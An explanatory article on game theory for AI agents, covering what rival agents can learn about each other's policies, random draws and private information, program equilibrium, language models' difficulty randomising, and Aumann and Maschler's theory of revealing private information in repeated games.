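# Why AI agents may keep their policies and private information hidden from rivals

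## What one AI agent can learn about another

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or an organisation with little supervision, for example by searching, negotiating, buying, selling or scheduling. Most current agents run on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. As more people and firms use agents, the agents meet each other more often, and how well each one does depends partly on what it can find out about the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has examined this problem for human players since the middle of the twentieth century. Unlike a human player, a program can in principle read another program's code or run a copy of it.

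Suppose an agent is shopping for a used laptop. Its user would pay up to $1,000 but hopes to pay $500, and the seller's agent would accept anything above $400. Any price between $400 and $1,000 leaves both users better off than no sale, but within that range every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. If the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit is $1,000, it can hold out for $990. If it knows nothing about the buyer, it has to guess, and a bad guess can prevent a sale that both users wanted. The buyer's agent therefore has to decide how much to reveal.

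Agents already make deals of this kind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. The answers went into each agent's prompt, the written instructions that a language model starts from. The employees carried out the trades from only one of the experiment's parallel markets, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In another, a buyer's agent opened by announcing that it had "up to $100" for a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for about $75, and the buyer's agent still got the price down to $65. Every participant had the same $100 budget, so the announcement probably gave little away, but a seller's agent that bargained harder could have started at $100.

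### Policy, draw and private information

The laptop seller's agent could learn three things about the buyer's agent. The first is its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, including any probabilities it uses. The policy might be to open at half of what the user would pay and, after each refusal, to walk away with probability 20% and otherwise raise the bid by $50. The second is the draw, the action that a randomising policy selects on one occasion, such as walking away after a particular refusal. The third is private information, the facts that one agent knows and its rival does not, such as the $1,000.

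A rival can know an agent's policy and still be unable to predict its next action if the policy involves chance. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability one third. A policy like this, which chooses among actions with set probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. Learning the robot's mixed strategy gives an opponent no advantage, but an opponent who can predict each move wins every round.

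An agent that knows a rival's policy can use it to infer the rival's private information. If the seller's agent knows that the buyer's agent opens at half its limit, it can tell from an opening bid of $500 that the limit is $1,000, without seeing the buyer's prompt.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, separates "strategic uncertainty" about what agents will do from "structural uncertainty" about the private information they hold, and counts both as main causes of failed cooperation. A language-model agent's private information can be a few lines of text. In the negotiation experiments of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the seller's prompt includes a block headed "private information" that gives the cost of producing a widget as 40 units of an invented currency. The buyer's block gives a value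 of 90 and a budget of 1,000. Each prompt also states that the other side's figures are private. Both sides would profit at any price between 40 and 90, but neither can tell this from its own prompt, because neither prompt contains both the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

Transparency here means how much a rival can learn about an agent's policy, draw or private information, and opacity means the absence of transparency. An agent can be transparent about one of the three and opaque about the others, so calling it "transparent" doesn't specify which of them a rival can learn about.

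Opacity also differs from unpredictability and deception. An agent that randomises can be unpredictable even when its policy is public. The rock-paper-scissors robot could publish its code and lose nothing, provided nobody can foresee its random numbers. An agent that keeps quiet about its $1,000 limit is withholding information, but it would be deceiving if it said its user could not go above $600. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, describes deception as "taking actions designed to mislead others", such as a seller making a used car look better than it is. Withholding requires no such act. The survey calls information "a strategic asset", which any selfish actor has a natural incentive to protect.

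Some agents stay opaque against their wishes because they have no believable way to disclose their policies or private information. In the used-car example, the seller of a good car would like the buyer to know its condition, but the buyer has no reason to take the seller's word for it, so the car may go unsold.

### Why unreadable players fail to cooperate

In game theory, a player's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. A best response is an action or policy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other players do. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

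Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so openness cannot help both players. Haggling over a laptop is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly overlap and partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive. These games can allow Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave no party worse off and at least one better off, such as moving from no sale to a sale at $700.

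The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of players missing a Pareto improvement. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates it with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and, we can assume, places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each gets 2 × 20,000, or 40,000 units. The table shows all four outcomes in tens of thousands of units, with Fund 1's payoff first.

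| | Fund 2 gives to the climate (cooperates) | Fund 2 cleans its own streets (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to the climate (cooperates)** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Fund 1 cleans its own streets (defects)** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Fund 2 cooperates, Fund 1 gets 5 by defecting instead of 4. If Fund 2 defects, Fund 1 gets 3 by defecting instead of 2. The same holds for Fund 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each fund then gets 3, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

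The funds are spending their last money, so they cannot rely on the threat of future retaliation, which often sustains cooperation in practice when players interact repeatedly. Promises do not help either if Fund 2 cannot see how Fund 1 makes decisions. Fund 1 can announce that it will give to the climate if Fund 2 does, but the announcement is not binding, and Fund 1 still does better by defecting.

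### Two programs that read each other

Suppose each fund hands its decision to a program that reads the other fund's program before acting. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that this is enough to make cooperation stable, even when the game is played only once. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

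Suppose both funds submit this copy-matching program. The texts match, so both programs give to the climate and each fund gets 4. If Fund 1 submits any other program, the texts differ and Fund 2's program defects. Fund 1 then gets 3 if its new program defects and 2 if it cooperates, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true of Fund 2. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace this technique back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

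The gain comes from agents revealing their policies. An agent that can read its rival's program can detect a switch to defection beforehand and respond, so the rival no longer gains by switching. If it couldn't read the program, it wouldn't notice the switch until the payoffs arrived. It can also check whether "I will cooperate if you will" is written into the rival's program as an instruction.

However, the copy-matching program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it defects against a version of itself that differs only in one comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Programs written for two different towns would be unlikely to match at all.

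Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, however its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes agents that cooperate based on mathematical proofs about each other's code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with limited computing time. Their program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has a valid proof that the opponent will too. Two copies of the program find such proofs and cooperate with each other if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other cooperates before it can cooperate itself.

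Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program, which cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, until one of these runs cooperates without running its opponent. The earlier runs copy that result, so both programs cooperate.

Programs that can read each other won't necessarily cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem: programs that read each other can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hurt it. In the funds' game, that minimum is 3. The funds can therefore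 also reach a program equilibrium in which Fund 2 always gives to the climate and Fund 1 gives only three times in four. Fund 1 then averages 4.25 and Fund 2 averages 3.5. Fund 2 accepts this because any other program would leave it with at most 3. Reading each other's programs thus lets the funds escape mutual defection but doesn't determine how they split the gain.

### Why the choice arises for software

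People cannot let others inspect their minds, but human institutions are partly visible to one another. Critch and colleagues observe that one company can read another's bylaws, and they cite earlier work on this partial visibility, called "translucency". *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, lists the ability to act on each other's source code among the things that could set AI agents apart from human players.

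A rival with access to an agent can read its code or, at some cost, run a copy in a simulation and watch what it does. A rival that is similar to the agent may not need this access. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) stress that developers can copy, branch and fine-tune agents (train them further for a purpose), and that sufficiently similar agents may predict each other with little communication. For example, if the two sides of a sale use the same shopping agent, near-copies of it may negotiate with each other.

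Language models can often predict how a game strategy will behave by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that randomise were harder to classify. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably do better.

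Those strategies were short Python programs, but a language model's policy lies in its weights, the numbers set during training. Hadfield and Koh note that there are hundreds of billions of these weights and that nobody can be sure what goals they encode. A rival that receives the file of weights may understand very little of it, but could still run it or check whether it matches another file, since Tennenholtz's comparison requires no understanding. Duclaux and colleagues say that in practice agents will often have less access than this. They may be able to send questions to a model without seeing its weights, or know only which company made it.

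An agent's policy depends on its prompt as well as its weights. In the laptop sale, the buyer's $1,000 limit is written in the prompt. If the buyer's agent reveals both its weights and its prompt, the seller's agent can check that its promises are genuine, but can also see the highest price it could charge. If the buyer's agent reveals only its weights, the limit stays private, but the seller's agent cannot rule out that the prompt contains an instruction to break those promises.

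## Randomising so that a rival cannot predict the next move

The rock-paper-scissors robot can safely reveal its policy because it gives each move the same probability and the move it draws stays hidden. In most zero-sum games, the right probabilities differ between moves, so an agent first has to work them out.

### Finding the right probabilities

Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. Player 1 gets 2 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and −1 if the coins differ. The game is zero-sum, so player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

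| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If player 1 always shows heads, a player 2 who knows this shows tails and wins 1 every time. Always showing tails fails in the same way, so player 1 should randomise. Let p be the probability that it shows heads. Its average payoff is then:

- 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, if player 2 shows heads
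- −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, if player 2 shows tails

If player 2 knows p, it will pick whichever of these is worse for player 1. Raising p increases the first figure and lowers the second, so the worse of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting 3p − 1 equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 0.4. Player 1 then averages 0.2 whatever player 2 does, and no other p guarantees as much.

Player 2 can make the same calculation. If it shows heads 40% of the time, player 1 averages 0.2 from either heads or tails, so player 1 cannot average more than 0.2. The most that player 1 can guarantee itself is therefore also the least that player 2 can hold it to. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two amounts are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This result is the minimax theorem, and the shared amount is called the value of the game.

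A policy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below this best guaranteed result when a rival knows the policy and best-responds. In the coin game, even a 50-50 policy can be exploited. It averages 0.5 against heads and 0 against tails, so a rival who knows the policy shows tails and holds player 1 to 0, which makes its exploitability 0.2.

| How often player 1 shows heads | Average if player 2 shows heads | Average if player 2 shows tails | Guaranteed | Exploitability |
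|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

Player 1 should show heads less than half the time, even though matching on heads pays more, because its probabilities have to stop player 2 from gaining by favouring one side. When player 2 loses a lot from a match on heads, a small chance of heads is enough to deter it from showing heads. If the prize for matching on heads rose from 2 to 5, the same calculation would put the best p even lower, at 0.25. People and language models both tend to get this wrong, as the experiments below show.

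The guarantee also limits what player 1 can win from a weak rival. Player 1's 40% policy averages 0.2 even against a player 2 who shows heads every time, when always showing heads would earn 2. But an agent that abandons the safe probabilities to exploit a weak rival becomes predictable itself.

### The policy can be public, but the draw must stay secret

Player 1 could announce that it shows heads 40% of the time. Player 2 would gain nothing from knowing this, because both of its actions give the same average payoff. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) states the general rule that an optimal public commitment to a mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts in a two-player zero-sum game. A commitment is a choice that the agent makes in advance and cannot later change.

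But if player 2 sees the draw, it shows the opposite side and player 1 gets −1 every time, whatever probabilities player 1 uses. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that in zero-sum games, being able to learn the opponent's action benefits only the player who learns it.

To stay unpredictable, an agent has to randomise after its rival's last chance to inspect it. Kovařík and colleagues compare the rock-paper-scissors robot, which chooses its move at random as it plays, with an owner who has three robots, each of which always plays a different move, and sends one at random. Without inspection, an opponent faces a one-third chance of each move in both cases. But a rival who inspects the robot that always plays rock knows it will play rock, because the owner made the random choice before the inspection.

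The same applies to an agent's prompt. The laptop buyer's agent from the previous section walked away with probability 20% after each refusal. If its user instead chose the number of refusals at random beforehand and wrote "walk away after the third refusal" in the prompt, a seller's agent that read the prompt could safely refuse twice.

A rival can also learn the draw by reproducing the random numbers behind it. Computers usually generate these with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A rival that knows the policy, the formula and the seed can therefore compute the draw before the agent acts.

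In an experiment reported in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), a program derived random numbers from a stored master seed and gave them to language models, which used them to choose between two options with stated probabilities. An audit later regenerated every number from the seed. The models nearly always followed a simple rule, such as choosing the named option when the number was below its stated probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed that rule in 1,076 of 1,080 decisions. Someone who had the seed during the experiment could have predicted nearly all of these choices.

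Reusing a random seed can reveal an agent's draw even if nobody steals the seed. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on newly generated zero-sum card games with betting. In one test, each model received the same prompt ten times to see whether it would vary its action. The calls to Google's models used a fixed seed, so each of those models repeated its answer. A rival who had seen the first answer would have known the other nine.

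Hiding a policy is still useful when the policy is not optimal. A 50-50 player in the coin game loses 0.2 only if its rival discovers the policy and responds to it. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much a rival can gain by reading an imperfect policy. They had three language models write complete playing programs for 20 of the card games. Other models then played against these programs, either with or without the program in their prompt. On the same deals, seeing the program raised a model's winning margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game.

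The researchers scored each model's play on five games that they could solve exactly, from 0 for the worst response to the program to 1 for the best. With the program hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. With the program disclosed, both scored about 1. The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way, so it apparently couldn't use the disclosed program. An agent's risk from revealing an imperfect policy therefore depends on how well its rival can exploit that policy after reading it.

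Many agents will have imperfect policies, because optimal ones are hard to find in large games. Conitzer notes that linear programming, a standard method, finds the optimal probabilities efficiently when the game fits in a table of actions and payoffs. But Shadarevian and colleagues solved only 27 of their 50 benchmark games, and most of the rest were too large to solve on one machine.

### When publishing the probabilities pays

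Outside zero-sum games, an agent can do better with a public policy than with a hidden one. Conitzer uses the following game, in which a leader chooses the row and a follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the leader's policy is hidden. Up gives the leader a payoff 1 higher than Down, whatever the follower does, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and each player gets 1.

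The leader wants the follower to play Right, but the follower will do so only if it expects the leader to play Down often enough. If the leader commits to Down and the follower can see the commitment, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. An announcement alone would not work, because the follower knows the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up.

A published mixed strategy does better still. Suppose the leader commits to playing Down 51% of the time and Up 49% of the time. The follower averages 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it plays Right. The leader then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards 50%, the leader's average rises towards 2.5. At exactly 50%, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses the standard term "strong Stackelberg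 equilibrium" for an optimal commitment with this tie-breaking rule, and calls the leader's payoff in it the "highest leader payoff".

The extra gain again depends on keeping the draw secret. If the follower sees which move the 50-50 policy has drawn, it plays Left after Up and Right after Down. The leader then gets 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. It would get 2 by committing to Down, so a leader whose draw will be visible has no reason to randomise in this game.

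| What the follower sees | Leader's policy | Leader's average | Follower's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor draw | Up | 1 | 1 |
| The policy | Down | 2 | 1 |
| The policy but not the draw | 50-50, with ties going the leader's way | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The policy and the draw | 50-50 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last column shows how the leader's gain affects the follower. Committing to Down is a Pareto improvement over the hidden policy, since the leader gains and the follower still gets 1. Under the published 50-50 policy, the follower gets only 0.5, so it would be better off if it had never learned the policy, or if it could also see the result of the draw.

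The leader also has to keep accurately to its chosen probabilities. If it plays Down 49% of the time instead of 51%, the follower switches to Left and the leader's average falls from 2.49 to 0.51. A cautious leader would play Down somewhat more than half the time, giving up a little of the 2.5.

The leader has this advantage in two-player games generally. If the leader publishes its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower was using is still a best response. The leader therefore does at least as well as before, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and it may do better by publishing a different strategy. If the follower might break ties differently, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere within a range. Conitzer reports that von Stengel and Zamir showed in 2010 that this range is still more favourable to the leader than the range of its Nash equilibrium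 payoffs.

This result concerns a leader that chooses the best policy to publish. Publishing a badly chosen policy can hurt the leader, just as committing to rock would hurt a player in rock-paper-scissors.

### Randomised security patrols

Security agencies have publicly committed to mixed strategies. Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two airport terminals at a time, and a successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the first terminal and 1 at the second. The attacker gets nothing at a guarded terminal, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and gets 1. If the patrol chooses at random, guarding the first terminal 75% of the time and the second 25%, the attacker averages 0.75 at either one.

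An attacker who watches the airport for months can learn the 75% but gains nothing from it. If the attacker also learns in advance where the patrol will be each day, it can always pick the unguarded terminal, which doubles its average to 1.5. The defender therefore has to keep each day's schedule secret, but not the method used to choose it.

In real security problems the defender may not know whether an attacker has been watching. Conitzer describes a 2011 result by Korzhyk and colleagues for a broad class of games in which a defender covers targets and an attacker picks one. If a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every optimal public policy for the defender is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game with hidden policies. The same patrol probabilities therefore make sense whether or not the attacker has been watching. The applications Conitzer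 cites include systems for Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard.

### Language models struggle to make random choices

A mixed strategy protects an agent only if the agent can carry it out. A language model writes by sampling each token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, but when a prompt asks for a random choice, it usually puts most of the probability on one answer.

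Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request many times. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Most of the models picked whichever answer had the higher requested probability. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more varied, to its maximum had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

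Newer models behave the same way. Foster tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) on choices between two options, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. The models reasoned before answering. When one option was more likely, Haiku and Gemini always chose it, and Luna chose it in all but 6 of 960 decisions.

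When the instruction called for a 50-50 split, Gemini chose the option it named 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when the prompt listed that option first and 67% when the prompt listed it second. A rival who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted Gemini's choices better than chance.

Asking for a random number does not help much either. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. It called 85% of coin flips heads. The same model could describe a requested set of probabilities almost perfectly in one answer, but it could not follow them when making one choice at a time.

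The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training. They measured the distance between the requested probabilities and the model's actual choices on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The distance was 0.24 for the raw model and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.44. Qwen2.5, another model family, did not get worse in this way when its developers continued training on text without instructions.

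West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much this predictability hurts a model at rock-paper-scissors. They compared the raw version of Llama 3.1 with four assistant versions. Each played against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. The program had access to the model's policy but not to the move it would draw, so a model that gave all three moves equal probability would have broken even on average.

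At the larger model size, the raw model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's assistant version won 17% and lost 67%. In a hide-and-seek game where an ideal player wins about 86% of rounds, the raw model won 76% and Meta's assistant version won 31%. The assistant versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

The models remained predictable even when they could see their own earlier choices. In one of Foster's tests, each model made ten 50-50 choices in a row with a record of the previous ones. Five of the six models moved close to an even split overall, but they did so by switching options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A rival could have predicted most of their choices by betting on a switch each time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, which is far more regular than real coin flips.

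An outside source of random numbers fixes this part of the problem. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. All six used it in nearly every decision that came with stated probabilities. The average gap between their choices and the stated probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. Yang and Zhang also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 matched the target probabilities when asked to generate the choice with code.

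It is less clear how well a model can randomise without a tool. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o step-by-step instructions for sampling, but these failed because the random number it made up was itself biased. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports more success with a prompting method that uses no external tool. With this method, a language model defended itself at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs, even though the programs could see the history of both players' moves and the model could not. However, if a model makes a random draw in its written reasoning, anyone who can read that reasoning before the move can see the draw.

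### Choosing the right probabilities is a separate problem

A model with a perfect random-number tool still has to decide whether to randomise and what probabilities to use. Foster tested this with a version of the coin game in which one player, Row, wants to match the other, Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, called Top, and left Column's prizes unchanged.

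Row should play Top half the time however large its prize, because its probabilities only have to stop Column from gaining by favouring one side, and Column's prizes haven't changed. Column should adjust instead, playing the action that risks a match on Top less often as Row's prize grows: 50% of the time when the prize is 2 times the base amount, 25% when it is 4 times, and 12.5% when it is 8 times.

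Without the tool, the models in Row's role favoured Top, the action that could win the big prize. At the highest prize, all six chose it at least 95% of the time, and human subjects in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt did so 96% of the time. Many of the models chose Top despite recognising that they should randomise. In all 16 of Gemma's answers that Foster read, the model calculated the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, wrote "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

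Foster then estimated how much an opponent could earn by exploiting each model. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's answers to find the opponent's best action and the other half to score that action. The table shows how much more this opponent earned than it would in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all prizes. It also shows how often each model used the random-number tool at the two higher prizes.

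| Model | Opponent's extra gain without the tool | Opponent's extra gain with the tool | Share of decisions using the tool at the higher prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 4% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% | 94% |

When the models had the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma stayed exploitable because it seldom used the tool once the prize was large. Nemotron used it almost every time but with the wrong probabilities. In Column's role at the highest prize, it played the risky action about 31% of the time instead of the correct 12.5%. Foster suggests supplying the tool and, where the right probabilities are known, stating them in the agent's instructions.

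*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five earlier models in a game where the equilibrium is to play as randomly as possible. The weaker models stuck to fixed choices whatever the prompt. The stronger ones randomised more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but stopped when they faced a weaker opponent whose patterns they could exploit. Giving up randomness can be sensible against a weak opponent, but it would be risky if the opponent were only pretending to be weak.

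### How much predictability costs the strongest models

Foster's models are mostly small or cheap, but Shadarevian and colleagues included the much stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the 27 card games that Shadarevian's team solved, the five best models broke even against an opponent that played the exact equilibrium, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

A model can break even in this test and still be predictable, because an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit patterns. In the coin game, if player 2 shows heads 40% of the time, player 1 averages 0.2 even by always showing heads.

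The researchers therefore looked separately at situations where the equilibrium randomises, and gave each model the same prompt ten times. No model reproduced the equilibrium's probabilities, but the older GPT-5.4 came closest. GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked model, changed its answer in only 9% of these situations.

A rival that knew these habits could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. These figures are calculated as if the model's other moves followed the equilibrium, so a rival that exploited every mistake could win more. They are also specific to card games, where a player that follows fixed rules is still hard to predict, probably because its moves depend on cards that the rival cannot see. In the coin game, which has no hidden cards, a fully predictable player 1 gets −1 instead of 0.2.

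Foster also measured how often separate copies of the same model make the same choice given the same prompt. Without the random-number tool, two copies in Row's role chose the same action at least 83% of the time in every version of the game, except for Gemini at the middle prize. A seller could therefore try to predict a buyer's agent by running the same commercial model on likely prompts. With the tool, two copies of Haiku in Row's role agreed only about half the time, so watching one would not have helped to predict the other.

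## Using private information without giving it away

In a card game, a rival cannot see an agent's cards but can draw inferences about them from the agent's moves, just as the laptop seller's agent could infer the buyer's limit from an opening bid. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes the resulting trade-off between exploiting private information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

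### A secret worth ignoring

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this trade-off in the 1960s. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the theory began in their reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

In one example, two players play the same zero-sum game repeatedly. Before the first round, chance picks one of two states with equal probability. The state then stays fixed, and only player 1 knows which it is. After each round, player 2 sees what player 1 did, but not the state or the payoff. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

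| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Top** | 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Bottom** | 0 | 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 |

If the game lasts one round, player 1 should play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. Player 2 can only guess the state, so player 1 averages a payoff of 1/2.

If player 1 plays this way in a long game, its first move reveals the state. After seeing Top, player 2 knows the game is in state 1 and plays Right in every later round. Player 1 earns at most 1 in total, so its long-run average is 0.

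Player 1 could instead ignore what it knows and toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom in every round. Player 2 then learns nothing from its moves. If player 2 plays Left, player 1 scores only when the state is 1 and the coin lands on Top, which has probability 1/4. The same holds for Right, so player 1 averages 1/4 for as long as the game lasts.

A known last round changes this, because player 1 has nothing left to protect after it. In a two-round game, player 1's best policy is to toss the coin in the first round and use its knowledge in the second, for an average total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If it uses its knowledge in both rounds, it averages a total of only 1/2. Over ten rounds, tossing the coin nine times and then using the knowledge earns an average total of 2.75, while using the knowledge from the start still earns 1/2.

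### How much to reveal

Player 1 could also reveal a little of what it knows. To see whether this helps, let p be the probability player 2 assigns to state 1, and let u(p) be the most player 1 can guarantee per round without using its knowledge. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, it averages xp against Left and (1 − x)(1 − p) against Right. As in the coin game, the best policy makes these averages equal, so x = 1 − p and u(p) = p(1 − p). This is 1/4 when player 2 thinks both states are equally likely, 3/16 when it is 75% sure of the state, and 0 when it is certain.

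Suppose player 1 plays the move that fits the state with probability 75% in the first round. It averages 3/8 in that round, 1/8 more than with the coin toss. But player 2 is now 75% sure of the state. If player 1 hides its knowledge from then on, it can guarantee only 3/16 per round, 1/16 less than with the coin toss. After two such rounds the first-round gain is gone, and player 1 falls another 1/16 behind in each later round.

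The same reasoning shows that, in general, player 1 gains by revealing information when a straight line joining two points on the graph of u passes above the curve at p. A revealing move shifts player 2's belief from p to p₁ with probability λ, or to p₂ with probability 1 − λ. These two beliefs must average to the original one, so λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ = p. If player 1 then reveals nothing more, its long-run average is λu(p₁) + (1 − λ)u(p₂), which is the height at p of the line joining the curve at p₁ to the curve at p₂.

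A function is concave if no line of this kind ever rises above its curve. Aumann and Maschler proved that player 1's long-run value is the concavification of u, which *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) defines as the smallest concave function that is larger than or equal to u. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives the theorem in symbols:

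v∞(p) = Cav(u)(p)

Here v∞(p) is the value of the infinitely repeated game when player 2 starts with belief p. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so its concavification is u itself, and player 1 cannot get more than 1/4 by revealing anything.

In other games, the informed player should use its knowledge openly. If each 1 in the table becomes −1, then u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between. Player 1 should now play Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2. Player 2 learns the state at once but can do nothing with it, and player 1 never loses anything. If player 1 hid its knowledge, it would lose 1/4 per round.

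In a third example from Aumann and Maschler's work, player 1 should reveal part of what it knows. Each cell gives player 1's payoff in state 1 and then in state 2, and the two states are again equally likely.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays Middle in state 1 or Left in state 2, and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 plays Right, and player 1 also gets 0 on average.

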